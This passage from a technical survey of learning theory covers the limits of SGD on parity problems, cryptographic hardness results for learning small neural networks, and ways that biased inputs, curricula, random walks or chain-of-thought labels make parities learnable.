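A network that only has to compute a parity can be much smaller. If a single unit does the counting, the zigzag network described earlier needs about 4n weights, including biases, for n input bits, or 40,000 weights for 10,000 bits. Raz's limit for 10,000 bits is four million bits of memory, or 250,000 weights of 16 bits each. A network with 100,000 such weights can therefore compute any parity on these inputs but has less memory than Raz's limit for learning one.

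Reading the same examples more than once weakens the limit, because the stored training set then acts as extra memory. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal that a learner reading the data twice still needs a number of examples that grows exponentially in √n if its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

The number of weights that change at each step also matters. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* shows this for SGD on single examples with on the order of log n bits per weight. If the number of weights that change per step grows more slowly than n/log n, SGD fails to learn parities on any network of polynomial size, even in 2^(n/24) steps. The construction for Gaussian elimination can work with on the order of n changes per step, roughly enough to store one equation.

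### Finding the algorithm by chance

One objection is that the designer has already solved the problem by building Gaussian elimination into the network. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) raise it in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, where they describe the algorithm in Abbe and Sandon's network as "hard-coded". Random initial weights would almost never produce the same network, because the circuit for Gaussian elimination grows with the amount of data, and the chance of drawing it shrinks exponentially.

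Goel and colleagues avoided this growth by reusing the same few weights across the whole network. They started with a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a fixed number of internal states and reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Each step changes only the cells near the current position, so a small network can carry out the step given a 3 × 3 patch of a grid. Their architecture applies the same small network to every patch in every layer, and each layer performs one step. The number of shared weights depends on the number of states s, but not on the number of inputs or examples.

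Training proceeds as follows:

1. The shared weights receive random values from a small fixed set and keep them throughout.
2. SGD processes the training examples one at a time and writes each into its own row of a separate memory layer, which starts at zero.
3. Given a new input, the shared weights run their program on the stored examples and the input, and the network outputs the program's prediction.

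The theorem compares this network with any learning algorithm that a Turing machine with s states can run. With probability at least

s^(−cs²)

for some constant c, a single run produces a predictor whose error is no higher than that of the algorithm on the same examples. The designer only has to set limits on the number of states and the running time. Since Gaussian elimination is a short program, the result covers parities.

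One run will almost certainly fail, so the full method restarts training many times and keeps the predictor that does best on a separate set of validation examples. For a fixed program size, the number of restarts does not depend on input length, and the total time is polynomial. But the number of restarts grows extremely fast with program size. For a program with s states, the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at most δ after about s^(cs²)·log(1/δ) runs. Goel and colleagues state a smaller number, with an exponent proportional to s, but this does not follow from the probability in their theorem. If c were 1, a program with five states would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ runs, and one with ten states about 10¹⁰⁰. They acknowledge that the constants are much too large for practical use.

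A program that tries all short learning algorithms and compares them on validation examples would give the same kind of guarantee. This idea goes back to Leonid Levin's 1973 work. Random text almost never forms a valid program in an ordinary programming language, whereas every choice of the shared weights in Goel and colleagues' network is a rule that the network can run.

### What the designer supplies

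In Abbe and Sandon's network for parity, the initial weights contain a method for solving equations but no information about the hidden set. The same network can learn any of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities on 100 bits, and it gets all its information about which parity is the target from the gradients. A network whose initial weights already contain the parity of the first 20 bits cannot do this. Abbe and Sandon rule out such cases by fixing the initial weights before drawing the target. By this standard, their network learns parities in the same sense that a program for Gaussian elimination does.

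The objection is still correct about the method. As Goel and colleagues note, a designer could replace Gaussian elimination with a search through all short programs. The designer would then not need to know how to solve any particular class, but would still be building in a learning algorithm, because the search is one.

The random version removes the built-in algorithm. The random draws and the validation set find its replacement, while SGD only stores examples. Goel and colleagues say that using gradients this way is far from making gradual progress on the loss. They concede that the winning program may work only for the one parity it was tested on. To find a reusable algorithm, they suggest choosing the shared weights by their average performance on several learning problems.

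These results disprove the unqualified claim that SGD cannot learn parities, but they do not show that it is likely to learn them in ordinary training. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that SGD starting from independent Gaussian weights fails to learn any target that has negligible correlation with every unit of the initial network. The later proofs for Gaussian weights support part of this conjecture.

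The construction in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* also depends on large steps, since a single update has to flip a stored bit. The paper considers smaller steps with proportionally longer training, and adds a little Gaussian noise to the initial weights and to each update. As the step size shrinks, the accuracy on parities falls to that of random guessing, provided that the first three derivatives of the loss stay bounded throughout training.

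## Small networks that no known efficient algorithm can learn

With specially constructed initial weights, SGD can learn anything that an efficient learning algorithm can, but nothing more. Some small networks compute functions that no known efficient algorithm can learn, and anyone who found such an algorithm could break widely used ciphers.

Nobody has proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these networks. Such a proof would show that P differs from NP, which means that a computer cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly find a small network that fits a given set of examples, and with enough examples that network would predict well. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that the same obstacle applies to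 SGD on single examples, because it can imitate every efficient learner. Unconditional results therefore cover only restricted learners, such as those limited to statistical queries. Results about every efficient learner depend on an assumption, usually that some problem from cryptography is hard.

### Finding a formula and predicting well

A learner can fail simply because it has to give its answer in a prescribed form. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, discuss an example from earlier work by Pitt and Valiant, in which the target is an OR of two ANDs, such as

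(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)

If the learner has to return a formula of the same form, the problem is NP-hard. But the same function also equals

(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)

The task is easy for a learner that may return formulas of this second kind. It starts with every OR of at most two inputs or negated inputs and deletes each one that is false on an example labeled 1. With 100 inputs, there are only about 20,000 of these ORs.

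Likewise, a proof that it is hard to find good weights for one small neural network architecture does not rule out that a larger network, or some other predictor, could do well. Kearns and Valiant therefore looked for functions that are hard to learn even when the learner may output any predictor that runs in polynomial time.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns an output, here a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from independent coin flips, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

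Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such functions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. For example, take a 128-bit key and a generator that turns 128 bits into 256. The function applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the second input bit to choose again, and continues through the input. The output is the first bit of the final string. For 100 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, but computing any one of them takes only 100 applications of the generator, so a network of polynomial size can compute the function.

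Such generators exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains how one-way functions imply pseudorandom functions, and how those in turn imply that learning is hard.

The last step turns a good predictor into an attack. Suppose some efficient learner reaches 51 per cent accuracy on labels from a pseudorandom function. An attacker is given an unknown function that is either pseudorandom or a table of coin flips, trains the learner on examples from it, and tests the resulting predictor on 40,000 new inputs. If the labels are coin flips, the expected accuracy is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, so an accuracy near 51 per cent indicates that the function is pseudorandom. If the pseudorandom function is secure, no efficient learner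 can have even this small advantage, whether it is gradient descent or a language model that writes programs.

The same argument works for the loss. Let p be the probability that the predictor gives to the label 1, and measure the loss in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. On a coin flip, the expected loss is

−½ log₂ p − ½ log₂(1 − p)

which is never less than 1 and equals 1 only at p = 1/2. A learner whose loss on the pseudorandom function was noticeably below one bit would therefore also give the attacker a test.

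A small network that contains the key has a loss of 0, so the Bayes optimum and the compute-bounded optimum for networks of that size are both 0. The learnability-bounded optimum for efficient learners, however, stays very close to one bit per label. This gap depends on the function being secure and the key being drawn at random, since a learner could always start with one particular key built in. If wrong keys give answers that match the labels only by chance, 138 examples almost always single out a 128-bit key, so a lack of data does not explain the gap. But searching all the keys could take 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

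*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) states that five layers of majority units are enough to compute pseudorandom functions, if it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A majority unit outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. Because the functions are pseudorandom, learning them is hard even on uniformly random inputs, and even when the learner can ask for the label of any input.

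Even a model with a single threshold unit can be hard to learn if it uses the unit repeatedly. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron* studies a unit that writes one bit at a time, computing each from the input and the bits it has already written. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such models from inputs and final answers alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) obtains a similar result for far fewer written bits under a stronger assumption, that there are local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. This result holds as long as the number of written bits grows with the input size, however slowly. Whether learning is also hard with a fixed number of written bits remains open.

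### A cipher as a learning problem

Kearns and Valiant took their hard functions from public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. In the RSA cipher, the owner chooses two large primes and publishes their product N and an exponent e. A sender encrypts a message x by computing the remainder of xᵉ after division by N. The owner decrypts the result with a secret exponent d.

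Take the primes 5 and 11, so that N = 55, with e = 3 and d = 27. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13. To decrypt it, the owner needs 13²⁷. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, it is enough to multiply four of the powers that result from repeated squaring:

| Power of 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 55 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 31 |

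The product 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 leaves a remainder of 7, which is the message.

In the learning problem, each input contains these powers of an encrypted message, together with N and e, and the label is the last bit of the original message. Anyone can compute the powers, so including them reveals nothing, but it means the network only has to multiply the powers that d selects and return the last bit. Threshold networks of polynomial size and constant depth can do this.

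An attacker can produce training examples without the secret key by choosing messages, encrypting them and labelling each ciphertext with the last bit of its message. If a learner trained on these examples could predict the last bit of unknown messages noticeably better than chance, the attacker could use it to recover entire messages, by a theorem of Alexi and colleagues. So if RSA is secure, constant-depth threshold networks are hard to learn even slightly better than chance. Kearns and Valiant proved the same under two other assumptions, one about factoring and one about recognising which numbers are remainders of squares.

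These networks are small only in that their size is polynomial. With 1,024-bit primes, each input has about 4.2 million bits. The examples also follow an unusual distribution, because almost no strings of that length are lists of powers. The proof does not cover learners that can choose their own inputs, but Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extended the result to such learners under the same three assumptions. They used a cipher that stays secure even when the attacker can have chosen messages decrypted.

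### Parity with noisy labels

Parity becomes a candidate for this kind of hardness when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, and a sum is correct only if it contains an even number of wrong labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* shows that the sum of s labels is correct with probability

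1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2

When η = 1/4, a single label is correct 75 per cent of the time, the sum of two labels 62.5 per cent, and the sum of ten only 50.05 per cent. On 100 bits, elimination typically adds together about 50 equations, so its result is correct almost exactly half the time. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote would require about 4⁵⁰, or 10³⁰, repetitions. Repeatedly drawing 100 examples until all their labels happen to be correct is faster, but it still takes about 3 × 10¹² attempts, and that number grows exponentially with the number of bits.

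Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster method, which uses many more examples so that it can add fewer of them together. For 100 bits, it could work as follows:

1. Divide each input into four blocks of 25 bits, and draw 4 × 2²⁵ examples, about 134 million.
2. Group the examples by their last block. In each group, add one example to all the others and then discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero.
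3. Do the same for the third block and then for the second. At least 2²⁵ examples remain, each the sum of eight original examples.
4. Look for an example whose first bit is 1 and whose other bits are all 0. There is about a 63 per cent chance of finding one. Its label, if correct, shows whether the first bit belongs to the hidden set.

With η = 1/4, this label is correct 50.2 per cent of the time. To determine the first bit reliably, the learner has to repeat the procedure a constant multiple of about 65,000 times, and it then does the same for each of the other bits. Each bit takes on the order of 10¹³ examples, compared with about 10³⁰ candidate sets. Using fewer, longer blocks would require more examples in each repetition but fewer repetitions. With the best balance, the running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n), which is below 2ⁿ but far from polynomial.

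This upper bound is unconditional, and it shows that some classes of functions can be learned efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. If the learner knows that the parity depends only on the first k bits, with k about log n · log log n, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. But the number of such parities grows faster than any fixed power of n, so no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn them.

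Cryptographers assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn noisy parities over all n bits, an assumption known as learning parity with noise. The noise keeps even the best possible loss above zero. With η = 1/4, a small network that computes the parity and gives its answer a probability of 3/4 reaches the Bayes-optimal loss of 0.81 bits. Under this assumption, the loss of efficient learners stays near one bit. A predictor that did noticeably better would have a large Fourier coefficient at the hidden set, and known algorithms could find that coefficient, and therefore the set, by evaluating the predictor at chosen inputs.

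*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies models that generate random bits one at a time, where each bit's probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of earlier bits. It proves that if noisy parity is hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such models from inputs and final outputs.

### One hidden layer on Gaussian inputs

Ciphers and random bit strings are unlike the data on which networks usually succeed, and smooth inputs might make learning easier. Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) tested this possibility in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, using inputs from Gaussian and similar distributions. Their target function sums an unknown subset of the n inputs and applies a nearly periodic wave to the result. A network with one hidden layer of roughly √n units can compute it, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the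 sharpness of the units.

Two such targets with different subsets are nearly uncorrelated. Fixing the inputs that the subsets share shifts the position on each wave, but the remaining inputs spread each sum over many periods, so the average output hardly changes. Song, Vempala and colleagues conclude that learning takes exponentially many statistical queries, even to do slightly better than a constant prediction. The result is unconditional, but it covers only queries that vary smoothly and have limited precision. For 10,000 inputs and units of ordinary sharpness, that precision corresponds to averaging about 10,000 examples, apart from constants, so the bound does not apply to gradient descent with much larger batches.

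Goel, Gollakota and colleagues removed this limit with a family of networks that are exactly uncorrelated. Each target depends on a hidden set S of k inputs and has one hidden unit for every list w of k signs:

f_S(x) = sum over w of χ(w)·φ(w·x_S/√k)

Here φ is the nonlinearity, x_S contains the inputs in S, and χ(w) is the product of the signs in w. For two inputs and ReLU units, this simplifies to

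f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

The output is positive if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Its size is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the function is a continuous version of XOR.

Flipping the sign of any input in S flips the sign of f_S, because it has the same effect as flipping one sign in every w. Functions with different sets S are therefore uncorrelated, for the same reason that distinct parities are. There are as many of these functions as there are sparse parities of the same size. When S contains ten inputs, a network with 1,024 hidden units computes f_S.

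Goel, Gollakota and colleagues proved that learning networks with m hidden units takes at least n^Ω(log m) correlational queries. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020), Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues independently proved a stronger bound of n^Ω(m). They also found a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with up to roughly √(log n) hidden units and only positive output weights. Positive weights rule out the cancellations that make the hard networks uncorrelated.

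Both lower bounds are unconditional, but only for correlational queries. They apply to gradient descent on the squared loss, whatever the size or architecture of the network being trained. The bound from Goel, Gollakota and colleagues also covers the logistic loss. Other queries can be much more informative. In the two-input example, the average of y²(xᵢ² − 1) is about 0.73 if input i belongs to the hidden pair and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs, 100 such queries are enough to identify the pair, while a learner that uses only correlations has to distinguish between 4,950 possible pairs.

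Labels of ±1 remove this advantage, as they do for parity. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues therefore also studied random ±1 labels whose average for each input is the output of a one-hidden-layer network, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. They proved an unconditional bound for this problem that covers all statistical-query algorithms.

### Two hidden layers

For exact real-valued labels, a general statistical-query bound seemed out of reach because Vempala and Wilmes had shown that a few queries are enough whenever any two functions in a class differ on almost every input. A single labelled example then identifies the target, so each query can return one bit of the target's position in a list of the whole class. Computing such a query may be extremely slow, but the lower bounds count only the queries.

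Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by using networks that often give the same output. They adapted a method from *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) that transfers hard functions of bits to Gaussian inputs. The sign of each coordinate of the Gaussian input serves as a bit. A ReLU network cannot compute a sign exactly near zero, so it uses a steep ramp there. If any coordinate falls on its ramp, every network in the family outputs 0.

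Anyone with examples of the original function can turn them into examples for the network by drawing a random size for each input, attaching the sign given by the corresponding bit, and setting the label to 0 if any input falls on its ramp. An efficient learner for the network would therefore also learn the original function. Daniely and Vardi's method adds two hidden layers to the network that computes the original function. Chen and colleagues needed to add only one for functions such as parity, which depend on a count with few possible values.

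Their first theorem applies this to parities. Any statistical-query algorithm that learns ReLU networks with two hidden layers needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The theorem is unconditional and requires no noise, but it does not cover every algorithm, since Gaussian elimination on the signs could still recover a parity.

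To cover every efficient learner, they replaced parity with a function from the problem of learning with rounding. Each example in this problem consists of known whole numbers and their sum under secret weights, reduced modulo q and then rounded. Rounding hides the sum's low digits, much as noise would. A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers could be used to solve this problem in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. Their second theorem therefore assumes that the problem can't be solved that quickly.

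Chen and colleagues also considered learners that can choose any input and see its exact label. Researchers had already found an efficient algorithm that uses this access to learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. Chen and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can learn all networks with some larger constant number of layers, even with this access, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds (learning with errors or decisional Diffie–Hellman). The proof again relies on pseudorandom functions.

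### The cosine neuron

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied a target that is hard for gradient descent but not, with exact labels, for every efficient algorithm. It is

f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x)

where x has d Gaussian inputs, w is an unknown direction of length 1 and γ is a known frequency. With 100 inputs and γ = 20, the cosine passes through 20 full periods for each standard deviation of w·x. A network with one hidden layer can approximate it closely with a number of units polynomial in γ. The cosine is one of the periodic targets for which the population gradient reveals almost nothing about w.

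Each exact label reveals γw·x up to a sign and a whole number. If the label is 0.809, for example, γw·x lies 0.1 above or below a whole number. For example i, with input xᵢ, this means

γw·xᵢ = sᵢθᵢ + Kᵢ

The learner can calculate θᵢ from the label, but it does not know the sign sᵢ or the whole number Kᵢ. With d + 1 examples in d dimensions, there are numbers λᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of λᵢxᵢ is zero. Multiplying each equation by λᵢ and adding them up eliminates w:

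sum of λᵢ(sᵢθᵢ + Kᵢ) = 0

Only the whole numbers sᵢ and Kᵢ are unknown. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm can find them in polynomial time. It searches for unusually short vectors in a lattice, which is the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors. Solving linear equations then gives w.

Song, Zadik and Bruna prove, without unproven assumptions, that d + 1 examples are enough. But their method requires label errors no larger than about e^(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For ten inputs, the labels must be correct to more than 400 decimal places, while standard double-precision numbers have about 16.

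With larger errors, learning becomes as hard as a lattice problem used in cryptography. Suppose that γ is at least 2√d and that an adversary can shift each label by an amount that shrinks only as a fixed power of 1/d. Any polynomial-time algorithm that predicts slightly better than always guessing the same value would then give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in every lattice. The hardness result therefore assumes that this lattice problem is hard for quantum computers, which is widely believed, although factoring is not. The data would still be sufficient, since an exponential-time search succeeds with a number of examples roughly proportional to d, even when the errors are a small constant.

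The cosine resembles parity in this respect, since a few wrong labels also defeat Gaussian elimination.

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness of periodic targets to ordinary networks with one hidden layer. Its labels have Gaussian noise whose size can shrink as any fixed power of 1/d. The result is conditional on the hardness of continuous learning with errors, a problem about hidden periodic structure in Gaussian data that Song, Zadik and Bruna also used. The table compares the results for networks on Gaussian inputs:

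| Targets and labels | Statistical-query learners | Every efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, exact labels | Hard with correlational queries, unconditionally | Open in 2022 |
| One hidden layer, small Gaussian noise | Hard with correlational queries, unconditionally | Hard if continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Two hidden layers, exact labels | Hard with any queries, unconditionally | Hard if learning with rounding is hard |

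Even a single threshold unit is hard to fit if the labels can be arbitrary. Huang and Juba (2026) prove this for units without a bias in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*. They show that, if the learning with errors problem is hard, then it is also hard on Gaussian inputs to find a unit whose error is close to the lowest that any such unit can reach.

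Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for learning networks with one hidden layer from exact labels, even when all the output weights are positive. The cosine cannot be used to prove that this case is hard, because the LLL algorithm learns the cosine from exact labels.

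## Parity with extra information in the training data

The lower bounds for parity assume uniformly random inputs, each labelled only with the final answer. Several changes to the training data reduce the computation needed to learn a parity over k of n bits from roughly n^k to a fixed power of n, without changing the target. Some of these changes require the trainer to already know which k bits determine the label.

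### Hidden bits that agree

No single bit correlates with the label when inputs are uniformly random, but Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, constructed a distribution in which every relevant bit does. The number of relevant bits is odd. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. The product of an odd number of equal bits is that same bit, so in this half the label equals each relevant bit. Over the whole distribution, the label has a correlation of 1/2 with each relevant bit and 0 with each irrelevant one.

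The first gradient step can use this difference. Daniely and Malach prove that after this step, some hidden units respond almost only to the sum of the hidden bits, and that further training combines these units to compute the parity. But the guarantee requires very long inputs. Ignoring constants, their error bound is below 1 only if n exceeds k³⁴, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits for k = 3.

Their aim was to show that networks can do more than linear methods with fixed features. For k up to n/16, a linear method with N features of size at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most B has a hinge loss of at least

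1/2 − √N·B/(2ᵏ√2)

on at least one of these distributions. With k = 50, a million features and B = 1,000, the second term is less than 10⁻⁹.

A trainer has to know the hidden set to produce this data. The set can also be identified from the inputs without labels, because any two bits in the set agree in three quarters of the inputs, while any other two bits agree in half.

### Bits that are mostly +1

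A trainer who does not know the set can change the balance of all the bits at once, making each bit +1 with probability p, independently of the others. Each bit then has average μ = 2p − 1, and the label has average μᵏ. If xᵢ is relevant, the product p_S(x)·xᵢ is a parity over k − 1 bits and has average μ^(k−1). If xᵢ is not relevant, the product is a parity over k + 1 bits and has average μ^(k+1).

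Part of this average arises only because the label and the bit each have a nonzero average. Subtracting the product of the two averages, μᵏ·μ, leaves the covariance:

- relevant bit: μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)
- irrelevant bit: μ^(k+1) − μ^(k+1) = 0

For a parity over ten of 100 bits, the covariance with a relevant bit is:

| Average of each bit (μ) | Expected number of −1s | Covariance with a relevant bit |
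|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.074 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.033 |

The covariance is largest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where it is about 0.74/k. For a parity over 20 of 100 bits, this maximum is about 0.037, and a few thousand examples are enough to separate the relevant bits from the others. With uniform inputs, a learner that relies on correlations has to search about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 bits. If each label is wrong with probability η, the covariance is multiplied by 1 − 2η, so the method also tolerates random label errors, which make Gaussian elimination fail.

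A network that finds the set can still predict poorly on uniform inputs. With p = 39/40, a 100-bit input contains 2.5 values of −1 on average, so the training data includes practically no inputs with around 50, the average for uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that networks trained only on biased inputs made many errors on uniform ones. They therefore used a curriculum, which presents training data in a chosen order, to switch from biased to uniform inputs partway through training.

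For even k, they proved that this works on a network with one hidden ReLU layer. The hidden layer learns the set from a single batch of biased inputs, and training on uniform inputs then sets the output weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the desired accuracy, the computation is of order n³k⁸, so the power of n no longer depends on k. This bound is for a loss based on the covariance between the output and the label. For the more common hinge loss, their bound is of order n¹⁹. The trainer needs a rough idea of k, because the proof of the first bound sets 1 − p in proportion to 1/k. With a fixed p, the computation grows exponentially with k.

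Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units to learn a parity over 20 of 100 bits, using the squared loss. With p = 39/40 in the first stage, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at 1/2 throughout the first stage and fell quickly after the second stage began. Without a curriculum, the network made no progress in 25,000 epochs.

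This method depends on the same parity applying to all inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel also studied functions that compute one parity when the number of +1 bits is below a threshold and a parity over different bits when it is above. A biased stage may contain only inputs from one side of the threshold and so give no information about the other parity. They proved that, for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages that ends with uniform inputs, noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of polynomial size fails to learn some function of this kind. The result requires initial weights that favour no input and a second parity over a number of bits that grows with n.

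### Sorting the same data

Cornacchia and Mossel's learner receives labels for biased inputs that an ordinary learner never sees, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the order of examples. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, gave both learners data from the same mixture. A small fraction ρ of the inputs is biased towards +1, and the rest are uniform. The curriculum learner starts with the biased inputs, which it finds by counting the −1s. If μ = 0.98 and n = 100, biased inputs contain one −1 on average and uniform inputs contain 50. The learner selects inputs with at most 25, and only about three in ten million uniform inputs have so few.

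For a fixed k of at least 6 and ρ of about n^(−3−δ), with δ > 0, a network with one hidden ReLU layer can learn the parity in about n steps if the data is sorted. Noisy SGD on unsorted data needs at least about n^(1+δ) steps on any fully connected network of similar size. With ρ this small, uniform inputs dominate most batches, so their gradients contain little information about the set.

The theorem bounds only the number of training steps. With n = 100 and δ = 1, only one input in 10⁸ is biased, so the learner has to examine about 10⁸ examples to find each biased one. The lower bound also assumes batches of at least about 10¹⁶ examples.

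In experiments with more practical settings, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on a parity over five of 100 bits, with μ = 0.98. When ρ was small, unsorted training needed about a million examples, which was also enough with uniform inputs alone. Sorting reduced the number of examples needed for some values of ρ, with the largest reduction at ρ = 0.01. With fresh examples at every step, sorted training took the same number of steps regardless of ρ, while unsorted training took more steps as ρ decreased. At ρ = 0.5, sorting made training slower.

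### Inputs that change one bit at a time

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, kept each input uniformly random but made successive inputs similar. The inputs follow a lazy random walk that starts at a uniformly random input. At each step, one randomly chosen bit flips with probability 1/2, and otherwise the input stays the same.

A flip changes the label exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the hidden set. A learner that records which flips change the label finds five hidden bits out of 100 after about 460 steps on average. The trainer only has to label the inputs along the walk, which does not require knowing the set.

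A network can extract the same information if its loss compares neighbouring examples. Let Δy be the change in the label from one example to the next and ΔN the change in the network's output. The temporal-difference loss is

½α(Δy − ΔN)² + ½(1 − α)(y − N)²

and α = 0 gives the ordinary squared loss.

If α = 1, all the hidden weights start at zero, and a small positive bias keeps every unit on, the gradient on the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of −Δy·Δxᵢ. For an irrelevant bit, this product is zero at every step of the walk, because the bit and the label never change together. For a relevant bit, each flip contributes +4 or −4. These contributions average to zero over all possible walks, but in a large batch they rarely cancel exactly. After one gradient step, only the relevant bits have nonzero weights.

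These weights can still be unsuitable for computing the parity. Every hidden unit starts out the same in this construction, so they all compute the same weighted sum of the bits. If the weights on three hidden bits are 1, 1 and 2, the inputs (+1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1) both give a sum of 0, although their parities differ. No choice of output weights can then produce the right answer for both. Most of the difficulty in the proof is in showing that such coincidences are unlikely.

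Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, for any fixed k, a number of examples proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to learn any function of k bits in which each bit has a noticeable effect. That number also contains a factor of 1/ε¹⁸, where the probability of failure is of order ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor alone is 10¹⁸.

They also prove a limit for convex losses that are computed separately for each example, such as the squared loss. If each batch covers a long stretch of the walk, its average gradient is close to the average for independent uniform inputs, which contains very little information about which bits the parity uses. For a parity over k of the n bits and batches of nᶜ examples, the bound rules out learning in about n steps only if k is greater than 6 and c is greater than 7. When n = 100, this means batches of more than 10¹⁴ examples, whereas the positive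 theorem uses batches of order n, so the two theorems do not compare the losses at the same batch size.

Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on a parity over five of 50 bits, using one example per step and either the ordinary squared loss or a temporal-difference loss. With independent inputs, neither loss led to significant learning. With inputs from a random walk, both reached high accuracy, and the squared loss sometimes performed better. The researchers leave open why the squared loss worked. One possible reason is that each step moves the output towards the current label, so a large error on the next, almost identical input indicates that the flipped bit is one of the five.

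Examples drawn from a random walk can help learning algorithms other than gradient descent. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Elbaz and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, some classes of functions are efficiently learnable from random walks but not from independent uniform examples.

### Labels for intermediate steps

A trainer who knows the hidden set can also label the steps of the computation. Let the hidden bits be i₁ to iₖ, with values 0 and 1. The running parities are

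z₁ = x_i₁, z₂ = z₁ ⊕ x_i₂, and so on up to zₖ

where ⊕ is XOR and zₖ is the final answer. If the learner sees the earlier running parities along with the input, each new label after the first is a parity of only two visible bits.

When the parity depends on ten hidden bits out of 100, a learner given only the final answer must choose among 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets. If the training data also includes the running parities, the first label is a copy of one of the 100 input bits. The second is the XOR of two of 101 visible bits (the inputs plus the first label), and the tenth is the XOR of two of 109. A learner that tests every possibility at every step makes at most 49,270 tests in total, and each label reveals one more bit of the hidden set.

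A chain of thought is a series of intermediate results written before an answer. According to *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn parity efficiently when their training data includes a chain of thought. After training, the model still has to write out the intermediate results before each answer.

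Tsilivis and colleagues prove that further training can remove this need. They study a simplified one-layer transformer. At each position, it adds up the bits so far with learned weights and applies a fixed zigzag function that turns a count into a parity. To compute the parity directly, the model must give weight 1 to every hidden bit and weight 0 to the others at the position of the last input bit.

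Training begins with the input followed by all the running parities. The second phase removes z₁, so the model must predict z₂ from the input alone. It can already compute z₁, so its prediction is wrong only when the second hidden bit is 1, and these errors identify that bit. The third phase removes z₂ as well, and so on. Each phase adds one new bit, as in a staircase function, and after k phases the model computes the whole parity from the input in a single pass.

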